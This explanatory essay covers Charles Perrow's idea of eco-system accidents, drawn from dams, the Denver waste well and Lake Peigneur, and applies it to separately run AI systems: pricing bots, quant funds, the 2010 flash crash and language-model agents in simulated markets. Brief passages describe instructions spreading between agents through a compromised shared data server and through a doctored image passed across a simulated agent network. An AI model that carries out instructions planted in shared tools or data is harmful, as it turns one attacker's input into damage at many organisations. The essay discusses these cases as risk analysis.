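# Perrow's eco-system accidents and unexpected interactions among AI systems

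## What Perrow meant by an eco-system accident

An eco-system accident is a failure in which systems that people believed to be independent affect each other through surroundings they share. The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term in *Normal Accidents*, his 1984 study of high-risk technologies, which was reissued with additions in 1999. His cases were physical: reservoirs that set off earthquakes, an army waste well that shook Denver, and a Louisiana lake that emptied into a salt mine in a few hours. The term might also fit AI systems that different firms build and run but that trade in the same markets, learn from the same text or draw on the same power lines. Whether it does depends on Perrow's definition, which is narrower than the name suggests.

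### Normal accidents

The term is part of a larger theory that Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he counted four failures there. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow blamed the accident on the failures interacting in a way that neither the designers nor the people who wrote the procedures had foreseen, rather than on bad operators or a bad valve.

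He traced such accidents to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect each other in unplanned or unfamiliar ways. It rises when parts sit close together, when one part serves several others, when there are feedback loops, and when operators have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. An assembly line has little of it, since a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has much more. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so a change in one part affects another before anyone can step in. The steps in a tightly coupled system must follow a fixed order and cannot wait, and there are few substitutes beyond those the designer provided.

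The two properties vary independently. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but "linear", Perrow's word for a system whose parts affect each other in planned and visible sequences. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and he expected small failures in such systems to interact, defeat the safeguards and spread before anyone understood them. He called the result a normal accident, or system accident. Component failure accidents are far more common. They result from the failure of one or more parts, and people already knew how those parts were connected.

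Perrow called system accidents "normal" because the structure of certain systems makes them inevitable sooner or later, however rare they are. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law said the only open question about a system accident is how soon it will come. Rival scholars dispute this inevitability. Perrow used the label sparingly. In *Accidents, Normal* he withheld it from the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, all of which he blamed on large and avoidable mistakes. Later, in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he also withheld it from the Fukushima nuclear disaster and kept it for cases where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system still fails.

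### When the boundary of a system is in the wrong place

*Normal Accidents* describes an accident inside a single ship, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis. On its way up the Mississippi, the tanker grazed a submerged wreck that some charts put in the wrong place. The wreck cut the hull exactly where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked through a shaft seal into the engine room. There it evaporated, and a spark ignited it, causing an explosion. No designer had linked the cargo to the engine, but these unrelated subsystems interacted because they happened to be close together.

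An eco-system accident has the same structure, except that the link lies outside what any designer regarded as the system. Perrow introduced the term in his discussion of dams, where he attributed such accidents to an "unanticipated expansion of system boundaries". A dam's engineers think of the system as a wall, a body of water and some gates, and leave out the rock far below. If the weight of the water makes that rock slip, then the rock was part of the system all along, and so was every building that stands on it. Perrow blamed people "who think on a small scale in an ecology that is large scale".

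Because the fault lies at the boundary between systems, inspecting one system alone can miss the danger. On Perrow's chart of industries, dams are linear, and mining is fairly loosely coupled and only slightly more complex than linear, so neither belongs with nuclear plants. An inspector who examined either one alone, even with an excellent checklist, could pass it as moderately safe and miss what would happen when its effects reached something next door. Perrow also observed that the environment can cause common-mode failures, in which several parts fail at once from a shared cause. A storm that floods two factories would be an example. An eco-system accident instead starts with what one system does, and the shared surroundings carry the trouble to another.

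Perrow's first cases were earthquakes that followed the filling of reservoirs. After engineers dammed the Colorado River in 1935, the new Lake Mead put ten cubic miles of water on the rocks beneath it. Some 6,000 minor earthquakes followed within ten years in an area that, by his account, had been free of them. He reported more violent disturbances at the Kariba dam in southern Africa. In India, an earthquake cracked the Koyna dam and killed 177 people who lived nearby. In any single case, the timing could be a coincidence.

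The US Army made nerve gas at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, ten miles from Denver, and needed to dispose of contaminated water. It tried holding ponds, but crops, livestock and wild animals died. It then dug a well two miles deep and forced the waste down under high pressure. About six weeks later the area had its first earthquake in some eighty years, and almost daily tremors followed. The pressurised water was opening old cracks, which let rock already under strain slide in jerks. The tremors continued after the pumping stopped because the water was still under pressure. Researchers at the National Center for Earthquake Research then took over part of an oil field and tested the effect deliberately. Earthquakes began when they pumped water in and stopped when they pumped it out.

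The feature of eco-system accidents that Perrow stressed most is that the link is unexpected and, even after the event, not "well understood or easily traced back to its source". He attributed this to novelty, because nobody has much experience of how a human-made material behaves in a place it has never been before. The Denver case suggests that this is a matter of degree. People suspected the well within a year, and experiment later confirmed their suspicion. Meanwhile, the army denied that the well could be responsible and kept pumping.

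### The cases Perrow left out

Perrow classed Love Canal, Seveso and the Santa Barbara oil spill as component failure accidents, caused by poor design, operator failure or equipment failure, rather than as eco-system accidents. All three look at first like eco-system accidents because in each a business released something into soil, air or sea, and the surroundings carried it to people who had no part in the business.

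Love Canal and Seveso were not eco-system accidents, because the companies responsible knew of the danger. Hooker Chemical knew that the waste it buried at Love Canal in New York State was toxic. By Perrow's account, the Swiss drug firm Hoffmann-La Roche knew that its pesticide plant at Seveso in northern Italy produced dioxin as a by-product, and would not allow the process in Switzerland. Plant officials had instructions to pay the neighbours promptly for farm animals that kept turning up dead, so the firm could not claim it thought the plant had nothing to do with them. When the reactor blew up one weekend with nobody attending it, a safety device protected the plant by venting the poison through a stack, and the wind carried it over the town.

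An eco-system accident therefore requires a shared environment and also that the people in charge failed to see the connection, and not just because they didn't look. By this standard, the first Denver tremors were an eco-system accident, but those that came after people had pointed to the well, while the army kept pumping, were more like Love Canal.

Perrow's eco-system accidents must still meet his definition of an accident, so they also exclude slow harm. The review in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law complained that this definition entirely leaves out ordinary pollution, which does a little damage at each step. The book mentions acid rain only briefly, as a harm that crosses state lines.

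Perrow expected more eco-system accidents because scientists who learned to reproduce natural processes in the laboratory would intervene in the eco-system more often without meaning to. His example was gene splicing, which is cutting DNA from one organism and inserting it into another. The microbiologist Robert Pollack was early to see the danger. When he learned of work planned by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, he worried that a hybrid of unknown infectivity might survive in human beings. He telephoned Berg, who was angry at first and then concerned. The call started the alarm that led to an international conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. No accident had occurred, but the episode is relevant to Perrow's subject because the biologists asked where their system ended before they had evidence that they had drawn its boundary wrongly.

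### Lake Peigneur

The most vivid case in the book is the loss of Lake Peigneur in southern Louisiana on 20 November 1980, which Perrow found "hilarious". He thought only the idea of an eco-system accident could explain it. *Report of Mine Inundation*, by Nichols, Wu and colleagues, gives the detailed record of the investigation and was published by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration in 1981.

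The Diamond Crystal Salt Company ran a mine in a salt dome, a plug of salt that had risen from great depth and now lay mostly beneath the lake. Its miners had cut large rooms on four levels, about 800, 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 feet deep, and left square pillars of salt to hold up the roof. Texaco held an oil and gas lease on the whole area under the lake. It had hired the Wilson Drilling Corporation to drill an exploratory well, P-20, from a wooden platform in less than 11 feet of water, about 2,150 feet southwest of the mine's main shaft. Texaco's engineers planned to drill down alongside the dome, roughly 50 to 165 feet from it, towards oil sands more than 3,000 feet deep.

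Drilling began on the evening of 18 November. Before 5 a.m. on the 20th, the drill pipe stuck at a depth the crew put between 1,228 and 1,248 feet, and the drilling mud stopped coming back up the hole. The crew pumped in more mud and pulled on the pipe. It weighed 78,000 pounds, but the load on the hook climbed past 200,000 and eventually past 400,000. The men heard popping sounds, and the platform began to tilt. They sent for a contractor to level it because they assumed some of its pilings had given way. As the tilt grew worse, the foreman ordered his men off. At 7:25 the rig turned over and sank out of sight, although everyone there knew the water was shallow.

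The rig was already in trouble when 48 miners and three visitors from Louisiana State University went down into the mine just before seven. (Popular accounts often give the number as 55.) Shortly after eight, the master electrician, Junius Gaddison, heard a banging noise on the 1,300-foot level and saw a muddy stream more than two feet deep coming towards him, knocking fuel drums together. He flashed the lights of the level below on and off three times, the signal to evacuate. He and eight others rode the cage straight from the 1,300-foot level to the surface. Further down, a maintenance foreman drove a truck to the far corners of the mine to fetch four men working beyond the lights. The remaining miners and the visitors went up to the 1,000-foot level, where the cage was waiting, and by 9:00 everyone was out, unhurt. The company had held evacuation drills in August and had gone over the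 plan again three days earlier.

After the drilling rig sank, the lake emptied into the mine within three hours, taking with it a tugboat, a string of barges and a second Texaco rig from the shore. A crater about 1,500 feet across opened in the lake bed, and some 65 acres of the shore slumped below the old waterline, including part of a botanical garden. Air rushing out of the flooded mine battered the cage in the air shaft. The Delcambre Canal, which normally drained the lake towards the Gulf of Mexico, reversed and flowed into the hole for two days until the lake was full again. Meanwhile, about 30 shrimp boats sat on the bottom of the canal.

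Diamond Crystal calculated, and the federal engineers agreed, that the fresh water could have dissolved at most 3 to 4.6 feet of salt from pillars, roofs and floors, depending on the mine level. The pillars were 75 to 240 feet wide, so the calculation does not support the claim, made in many retellings, that the water dissolved pillars throughout the mine and brought it down. However, the calculation addressed whether the dome would stay stable once the mine was full of brine, so it does not show what fast-moving water did near the breach in the first hours.

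Diamond Crystal sued Texaco the next day, and Texaco countersued within the week. In 1983 Texaco and Wilson settled out of court, paying Diamond Crystal $32 million. The three companies together paid another $12.8 million to the botanical garden. No court ruled on who was at fault.

### Did the two companies think they were independent?

Nichols and colleagues did not establish that Texaco drilled in the wrong place, though 64 Parishes, a Louisiana magazine, blames an incorrect measurement by the oil company. On the day of the flood, Texaco supplied its survey data, and officials of both companies plotted the well on Diamond Crystal's map of the 1,300-foot level. The mark fell just inside a mined-out area. The depth is also consistent with the drill reaching that level. If the crew measured from the rig floor, as in its logs, the drill got stuck between 1,200 and 1,220 feet below sea level,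 and the roof of the level lay at 1,211. But the mark was close to the edge of the mined-out area, so this evidence depends on the accuracy of the survey and the map, and nobody could enter the flooded mine to check either.

The drill could have hit the mine even if the rig stood exactly where the planners wanted it. The surveyors had staked the site in 1979, verified their angles, and returned in 1980 to confirm that the stake was undisturbed. But Texaco's map of the dome had contours only every 1,000 feet and no information above the 1,000-foot line. The company supplemented the map with seismic surveys and the logs of older wells.

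The investigators could not tell whether the mine or the drilling failed first. Diamond Crystal's consultants had warned in 1971 that the dome above the 1,300-foot level was unstable, and in January 1980 they had marked a "critical creep deformation zone" over the part of the mine where the water later appeared. The salt might have given way and seized the drill. The drill might have pierced the mine, or come close enough to break it. Or drilling might have caused a structure already weakened by mining to fail, which would be the kind of interaction between failures that interested Perrow. Nichols and colleagues did not rule out any of these explanations.

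The companies knew of each other, so they were not entirely independent. When Texaco applied for a federal permit to dredge a channel to the site, the authorities gave public notice, and Diamond Crystal alone objected. It worried that the work would silt up the channel its salt barges used, and it asked what would happen to a proposed levee if the well turned out dry. The application gave the exact position of the hole, which neither Diamond Crystal nor anyone else contested. The state's drilling rules did not mention mines, and the federal mine inspectors had no authority over oil wells.

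People lower in the ranks knew even less. Nobody had told the drill crew that they might touch the salt dome or that the mine might lie beneath their platform. Salt would have thickened the returning mud, but the man responsible for watching it was also helping to repair a pump that night. Once the pipe had stuck, the rig's supervisors called their own offices. They learned from a tugboat crew that the mine was flooding, almost an hour after their rig had sunk.

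Lake Peigneur therefore fits Perrow's idea only in part. It doesn't fit if the operators must have thought their systems were independent, because the companies had already dealt with each other over this same well. They argued about the water they shared but overlooked the salt, which they also shared. The case does fit the looser wording, an unanticipated expansion of system boundaries, because the permit process treated the well as a matter of dredging and navigation. The link was also only partly difficult to trace. Diamond Crystal suspected the rig while the water was still coming in, yet months of investigation could not settle what had caused what. If someone eventually proved a simple surveying error, the accident would look much more like the component failures that Perrow set aside.

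Nichols and colleagues proposed that drilling and mining companies meet before any drilling that might affect a mine, draw up a joint map of the proposed hole and the workings, and prepare a common emergency plan. This is sound advice for companies that already know of each other, but it would have done little to help the army at Denver, which had no reason to think, when it dug its well, that it needed to consult a city ten miles away.

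## How the concept applies to AI, and the objections to it

An eco-system accident among AI systems would have to pass between separately run systems by a link that their operators had not seen. Several other kinds of failure resemble it:

- A normal accident inside one system can be just as surprising, but a single organisation is responsible for all the parts.
- A common-mode failure does not require any system to affect another.
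- A cascade along a known link spreads through a connection that somebody designed, as when one program feeds its output to the next.
- An economic externality is a cost that one party's activity puts on others, and everyone may understand it perfectly well.
- In deliberate collusion or an attack, somebody intends the interaction, whereas nobody intends an accident.

With AI, common-mode failures are especially easy to mistake for eco-system accidents. If a hundred companies build their chatbots on the same flawed language model, all hundred chatbots can fail on the same day without affecting each other, which is a common-mode failure. If one company's chatbot spreads errors across the web and another company unknowingly trains a model on them, the first company's system has affected the second's, and this could be an eco-system accident.

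### How false independence distorts an estimate

People who wrongly assume that systems are independent can enormously underestimate the risk of a joint failure. Suppose that ten AI systems each shut down on 1% of days. If they are independent, the probability that all ten shut down on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is about once in 270 million billion years. If a shared trigger stops all ten at once and occurs once in 1,000 days, the probability is about 10^-3, or once in just under three years.

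No single system's record would reveal the mistake. If the trigger caused a tenth of a system's shutdowns, the system would still be down on 1% of days, as its owner expected. Two owners could find it by comparing their records. Independent systems would both be down on the same day about once in 27 years, but with the trigger this would happen about every two and a half years.

This is a common-mode failure because the trigger comes from outside, but the result is similar if the failure starts in one of the ten systems. Suppose each system fails by itself on 1% of days, and each such failure has a 1% chance of bringing down the other nine. The probability that all ten go down together on a given day is then about 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is again 10^-3. Each system's failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, and its owner could easily attribute the difference to chance.

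### How Perrow's theory reached AI research

The first writers to apply Perrow to AI used his general theory of complexity and tight coupling, not his narrower idea of an eco-system accident. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because their workings are opaque, they act fast, and extra safety devices add parts that can fail in new ways. He came closest to the narrower idea when he remarked that unexpected interactions between rival systems in cyberspace might escalate into a "flash war". He also proposed that regulators encourage variety in the design of AI systems. This would help more against common-mode failures than against eco-system accidents, because systems with different designs can still disturb each other.

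Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, also kept to the general theory. They judged the AI of the time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected coupling to tighten as designers joined more models together, and gave the example of a self-driving car with a language model connected to its brakes and steering. An accident in such a car would be a normal accident inside one product. They added two properties to Perrow's complexity and tight coupling: availability, because almost anyone can obtain the technology, and incompleteness, because AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Availability also bears on eco-system accidents, because as more people run such systems, each of them can know less about what the others are doing.

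Later work deals more directly with systems that belong to different owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the goals of the AI agents involved. An agent is a program that carries out a task with some independence. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. An eco-system accident fits none of these categories well, because the systems involved may have no goals that concern each other. It fits better among the seven "risk factors" that the paper lists separately, which include feedback between systems that adapt to one another. Hammond and colleagues also observe that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network.

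In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the Fraunhofer institute in Berlin gave a longer list of 17 risks in seven categories. These included herding, the mismanagement of shared resources and a "lack of system-level safety", in which safe components combine unsafely. They drew the risks from earlier publications and imagined scenarios, including one about an electricity grid and one about welfare, so the list describes possible problems rather than documented failures.

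In the welfare scenario, one agency's software marks a claimant as high risk and passes the label to other agencies. When their software agrees, officials take this as independent confirmation, although the agreement comes from similar data and designs. Somebody connected the agencies' databases on purpose, so this part is a cascade along a known link. A later step is closer to Perrow's idea. Claimants who distrust the agencies stop applying, the software treats the drop in applications as a fall in need, and budgets shrink. Darius and colleagues extrapolated from real cases such as SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, but the full sequence is conjecture.

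The framework closest to Perrow's concept appears in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. It divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no central authority. In this third tier, errors and malicious instructions can spread between agents that have "no direct relationship" through shared tools and datasets, misplaced trust in another agent's output, or market and reputation signals.

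Reid and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical data server that volunteers maintain and many companies' agents use. The operator does not know who the users are, and the users do not know each other. An attacker alters the server's responses, and within hours the same hidden instructions are running at dozens of organisations. The example includes the shared medium and mutual ignorance that Perrow described, but adds an attacker. The studies that Reid and colleagues cited for this kind of spread also mostly concern attacks, so there is less evidence that unintentional errors spread the same way.

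### The argument in four premises

The worry common to these works can be set out as an argument about AI systems that different organisations run:

1. Developers build and test each system as if the others did not affect it.
2. The systems act on, and take readings from, a shared medium.
3. Effects pass through that medium faster than people can respond.
4. Nobody observes the whole.

Therefore, testing each system alone cannot bound the risk that they will fail together.

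The first two premises are enough to support the conclusion. If ten systems each fail on 1% of days, the probability that all ten fail on the same day could be anywhere from zero to 1%. Even that upper limit holds only if someone measured each system's rate while the other nine were running. The premises about speed and observation explain why people might also miss the problem during operation. The conclusion is modest, since a risk that nobody has bounded may still be small.

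Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation", and that they knew of no security tests of leading models that covered more than one system. To show why this matters, they ran a small experiment. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on a rule, which they attributed to India, of pulling over to the left. Another model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose what to do. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each copy could follow its own rule and still block the road. The researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often such clashes occur in practice.

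Expert advice has since moved towards joint testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, and testing how agents behave together even when each agent has passed its tests alone.

A company that tests a system alone does not necessarily believe that the system is independent. It may know that its trading program moves prices that other programs respond to, but leave this out of its tests because it is hard to simulate. By Perrow's standard, a resulting accident would be more like Love Canal than like the first Denver tremors. Published warnings make it harder for companies to plead ignorance, although a company can know that AI systems might interact without knowing about a particular link.

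Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026, and found that companies rarely connected their agents deliberately. But agents working for different employees may still interact through the documents, calendars and code that those employees share. These unplanned interactions are closer to Perrow's idea than interactions within a planned team of agents would be. Agents also increasingly depend on tools that other AI systems helped to write. Reid and colleagues cited work by the UK AI Security Institute on the servers that supply agents with tools, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

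Text can also be a shared medium. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite it tried to answer the questions from the new version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models might lose less, but the experiment shows how errors that are tolerable at one step can add up when each system starts from another's output.

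The premise that errors spread too fast for people to stop them holds in some fields but not in others. Maas argued that it can hold in fast markets, in cyberspace and on the battlefield. He contrasted these with software that advises courts on sentencing, which can be badly biased but leaves people time to check its advice. Hammond and colleagues described a simulation by other researchers in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. The simulation tested an attack on agents that contacted each other directly, so it is evidence about how fast problems can spread, not about accidents.

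Perrow's own cases unfolded at different speeds. Lake Peigneur emptied within hours, but the Denver tremors took weeks to begin. Speed therefore does not define an eco-system accident, though it affects how much harm occurs before anyone can act.

Whether anyone can observe a whole system of AI agents depends on who runs it. A company that governs all its agents can log everything they do, and the operator of a shared marketplace can require records from its members. On the open internet, Reid and colleagues found no authority that could do either, and no way for a company to check how many of the agents it meets run on the same underlying model. The argument that no one can observe the whole system is therefore strongest for agents on the open internet and weakest for those inside one company. Even complete records would not always show what went wrong, because some outcomes have no single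 point of failure.

### Objections

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued that Perrow's terms are too loose to test. If nobody can measure complexity or coupling, it is easy to call a system complex once it has failed. Disagreements over particular cases give his argument some support. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow did not count it as a normal accident.

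Some scholars have treated US air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system that nevertheless has few accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that it is neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The system's designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes.

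The narrower concept is easier to test in one respect. An investigator can count how often systems fail together and compare that with the rate expected if they failed independently, without having to score how complex each system is. But the count would not distinguish an eco-system accident from a common-mode failure, or show what the operators knew. At Lake Peigneur, even a long investigation established only part of what they knew.

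Dulac and colleagues objected instead that Perrow was too pessimistic. He thought that nobody should build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic, because efforts to make them safer only add complexity. They agreed that backup devices often add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they pointed out that engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. By analysing hazards, engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without foreseeing each one, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why a ship might sink.

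*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this approach to AI. The analyst decides which losses to avoid and identifies the system states that come before them. Engineers then redesign the system so that it cannot enter those states, or add controls that return it to normal. Reid and colleagues suggested hard limits on how fast an AI agent acts, how much it spends and how often it uses a tool. These limits could contain a problem whatever its source.

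This objection is a good answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it helps less with deciding where a system ends. Analysts have to make that decision before they analyse the hazards, and people get it wrong in eco-system accidents. Leveson includes as much of the surroundings as the analysis needs. A company can include someone else's AI agent in its analysis, but it cannot inspect or redesign that agent. A device that protects one system can also harm its neighbours, as at Seveso. For example, data centres that switch to their own power when the grid falters can disturb the grid further.

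Leveson's approach may suit AI better than Perrow's general theory. Perrow concentrated on interacting failures, whereas Dulac and colleagues noted that accidents can also happen when every component is working. Two AI systems could harm each other while both did exactly what their designers wanted, just as the army's well at Denver disposed of waste as intended but also triggered earthquakes.

The most serious objection is the shortage of cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warned that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, but judged that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Even the failures they had in mind are mostly common-mode failures. Defenders of the concept can reply that companies have only begun to deploy agents in large numbers, and that joint failures are hard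 to see when each company keeps its own records. Both points are reasonable, but they only explain why evidence might be missing. Older automated systems, especially in trading and pricing, have left a longer record, but Bengio and colleagues thought it unclear how far research on conventional software and earlier AI applies to agents built on language models.

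## AI systems that share markets and training data

Two booksellers on Amazon provide a simple case of automated systems disturbing each other through a market. In April 2011 both offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for millions of dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them, as he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

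Either rule is harmless against a seller whose price never changes. If the rival charges $100, the first rule sets a price of $99.83, the second sets $127.06, and the price stays there. But when the two rules respond to each other, each full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, $100 passes $23 million in 52 rounds, less than two months at one round a day. Any two rules of this kind drive prices up without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1. Bordeebook could have charged up to about 0.17% more than profnath without starting the spiral.

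When Eisen's laboratory first noticed the listing, the more expensive copy cost about $2.2 million. Ten rounds later, on 18 April, it reached $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. He thought bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

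If Eisen was right, each seller knew that the other's price mattered but treated it as a fact about the market rather than a response to its own price. This is a small example of Perrow's misplaced boundary. In other respects the case falls short of an eco-system accident, because Eisen reported no harm and traced the link within days from public prices.

### Two crashes before language models

Trading programs have caused larger losses that were harder to explain. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable American hedge funds lost heavily while the overall stock market was fairly calm. Most were quantitative "market-neutral" funds, which use computer models to choose shares. Such a fund buys shares that its model rates as underpriced and sells short those it rates as overpriced, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.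 The two sides are about equal in value, so the gains and losses from a move in the whole market should roughly cancel out.

*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments. Such a fund sells the shares it owns, which lowers their prices, and buys back the shares it has shorted, which raises their prices. Any other fund with similar positions loses on both sides. Those losses led other funds to cut their positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction.

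The two researchers had no access to the funds' books, so they simulated a simple, similar strategy. Each day it bought the previous day's losing shares and shorted the winners. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, a total of 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its daily returns in 2006. On 10 August it gained 5.92%. Such a quick rebound suggests that the losses came from forced selling that had ended, rather than from bad news about the companies. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on both 7 and 8 August. Many real funds had borrowed to enlarge their positions, which multiplied their losses, and the press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far.

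Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, used records of individual trades to look for the start of the trouble. They found signs of a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. They also inferred that some market makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, withdrew starting on 8 August.

In 2007 Khandani and Lo assumed that people inside the funds knew what had happened. By 2008 they thought that even these people might not have been "fully aware of the broader milieu". Managers might have cut their positions without realising how many others held the same shares. Khandani and Lo warned in both papers that all their evidence was indirect.

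The market crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes. The American futures and securities regulators investigated it together and released their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). According to their account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

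High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts and passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to regulators' figures reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A contract counts towards volume each time it changes hands, so for every 1,000 contracts the traders passed around, the selling program could sell about 90 more.

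By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. The disruption had also spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

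Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Together with slower market makers, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The programs could therefore contribute to a crash while working as usual. Some analysts dispute the big seller's role. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller never placed orders for immediate execution, but two economists found that half its orders were of that kind.

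The losses of 2007 fit Perrow's concept better than the crash of 2010. Traders in both cases knew that they shared a market with others. But in 2007 a fund could not see that its rivals held the same shares, and it had little reason to expect another firm's mortgage losses to affect it. Even a year later, economists could only infer the link. In 2010 many firms had built programs to react to one another's orders, and other traders deliberately kept the prices of futures and shares in line, so much of the damage spread through known links. Regulators with access to trading records reconstructed the events in under five months. Since nobody had foreseen that particular loop, the crash looks more like a normal accident in which the whole market was the system.

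Similar models had led the funds to similar holdings, but in 2007 this similarity caused losses only after one fund's sales moved the prices of shares that the others owned. The losses therefore depended on an interaction between the funds, so 2007 was not simply a common-mode failure.

### Language models in simulated markets

A language model that trades can change its strategy as it goes, which makes its effect on a market harder to predict from its earlier behaviour. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested this by repeating an experiment that economists had once run with human volunteers. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and their forecasts determine the price:

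price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60, which is the value that the dividends justify. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a shared mistake produces a price close to the mistaken forecast. Agents earned more for accurate forecasts. They knew the average dividend and the interest rate, but not the formula or how many other agents were in the market.

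The researchers first tested 15 models separately, running markets with six copies of each. They defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five models formed bubbles, one of them only in some runs. Seven formed none but mostly made biased forecasts, and three stayed at or very near 60. The human volunteers had formed bubbles in five of six markets, so the instability is not unique to AI.

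Next, the team put six different models into one market. In earlier markets made up of copies of a single model, only two of the six had formed bubbles, and two others had settled at or near 60. The mixed market formed bubbles in 26 of 50 runs with the same line-up, sometimes after a long calm. The price rose well above 650 because the two steadiest models had begun to follow the trend. If they had kept forecasting 60, it could not have risen much above that level.

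Saxena and colleagues placed one steady model among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which reliably produces price bubbles, to see what would change. Google's Gemini-3-Flash soon began to forecast what the other agents would forecast. It earned an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen copies, and made the price swings larger. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, earning only 320.1 points but dampening the swings.

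A developer who had tested Gemini-3-Flash only with copies of itself would have seen a perfectly stable market. This is direct, if artificial, evidence that testing systems separately cannot bound the risk they create together. It also counts against Maas's proposal to rely on variety for safety, because variety made the outcome less predictable here. Real markets differ from this simulation in important ways. In the simulation, the price formula builds in strong feedback, each agent has a sixth of the influence on the price, and nobody can bet against a bubble. Instructions may also help. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging particular biases made bubbles much smaller in another simulated market.

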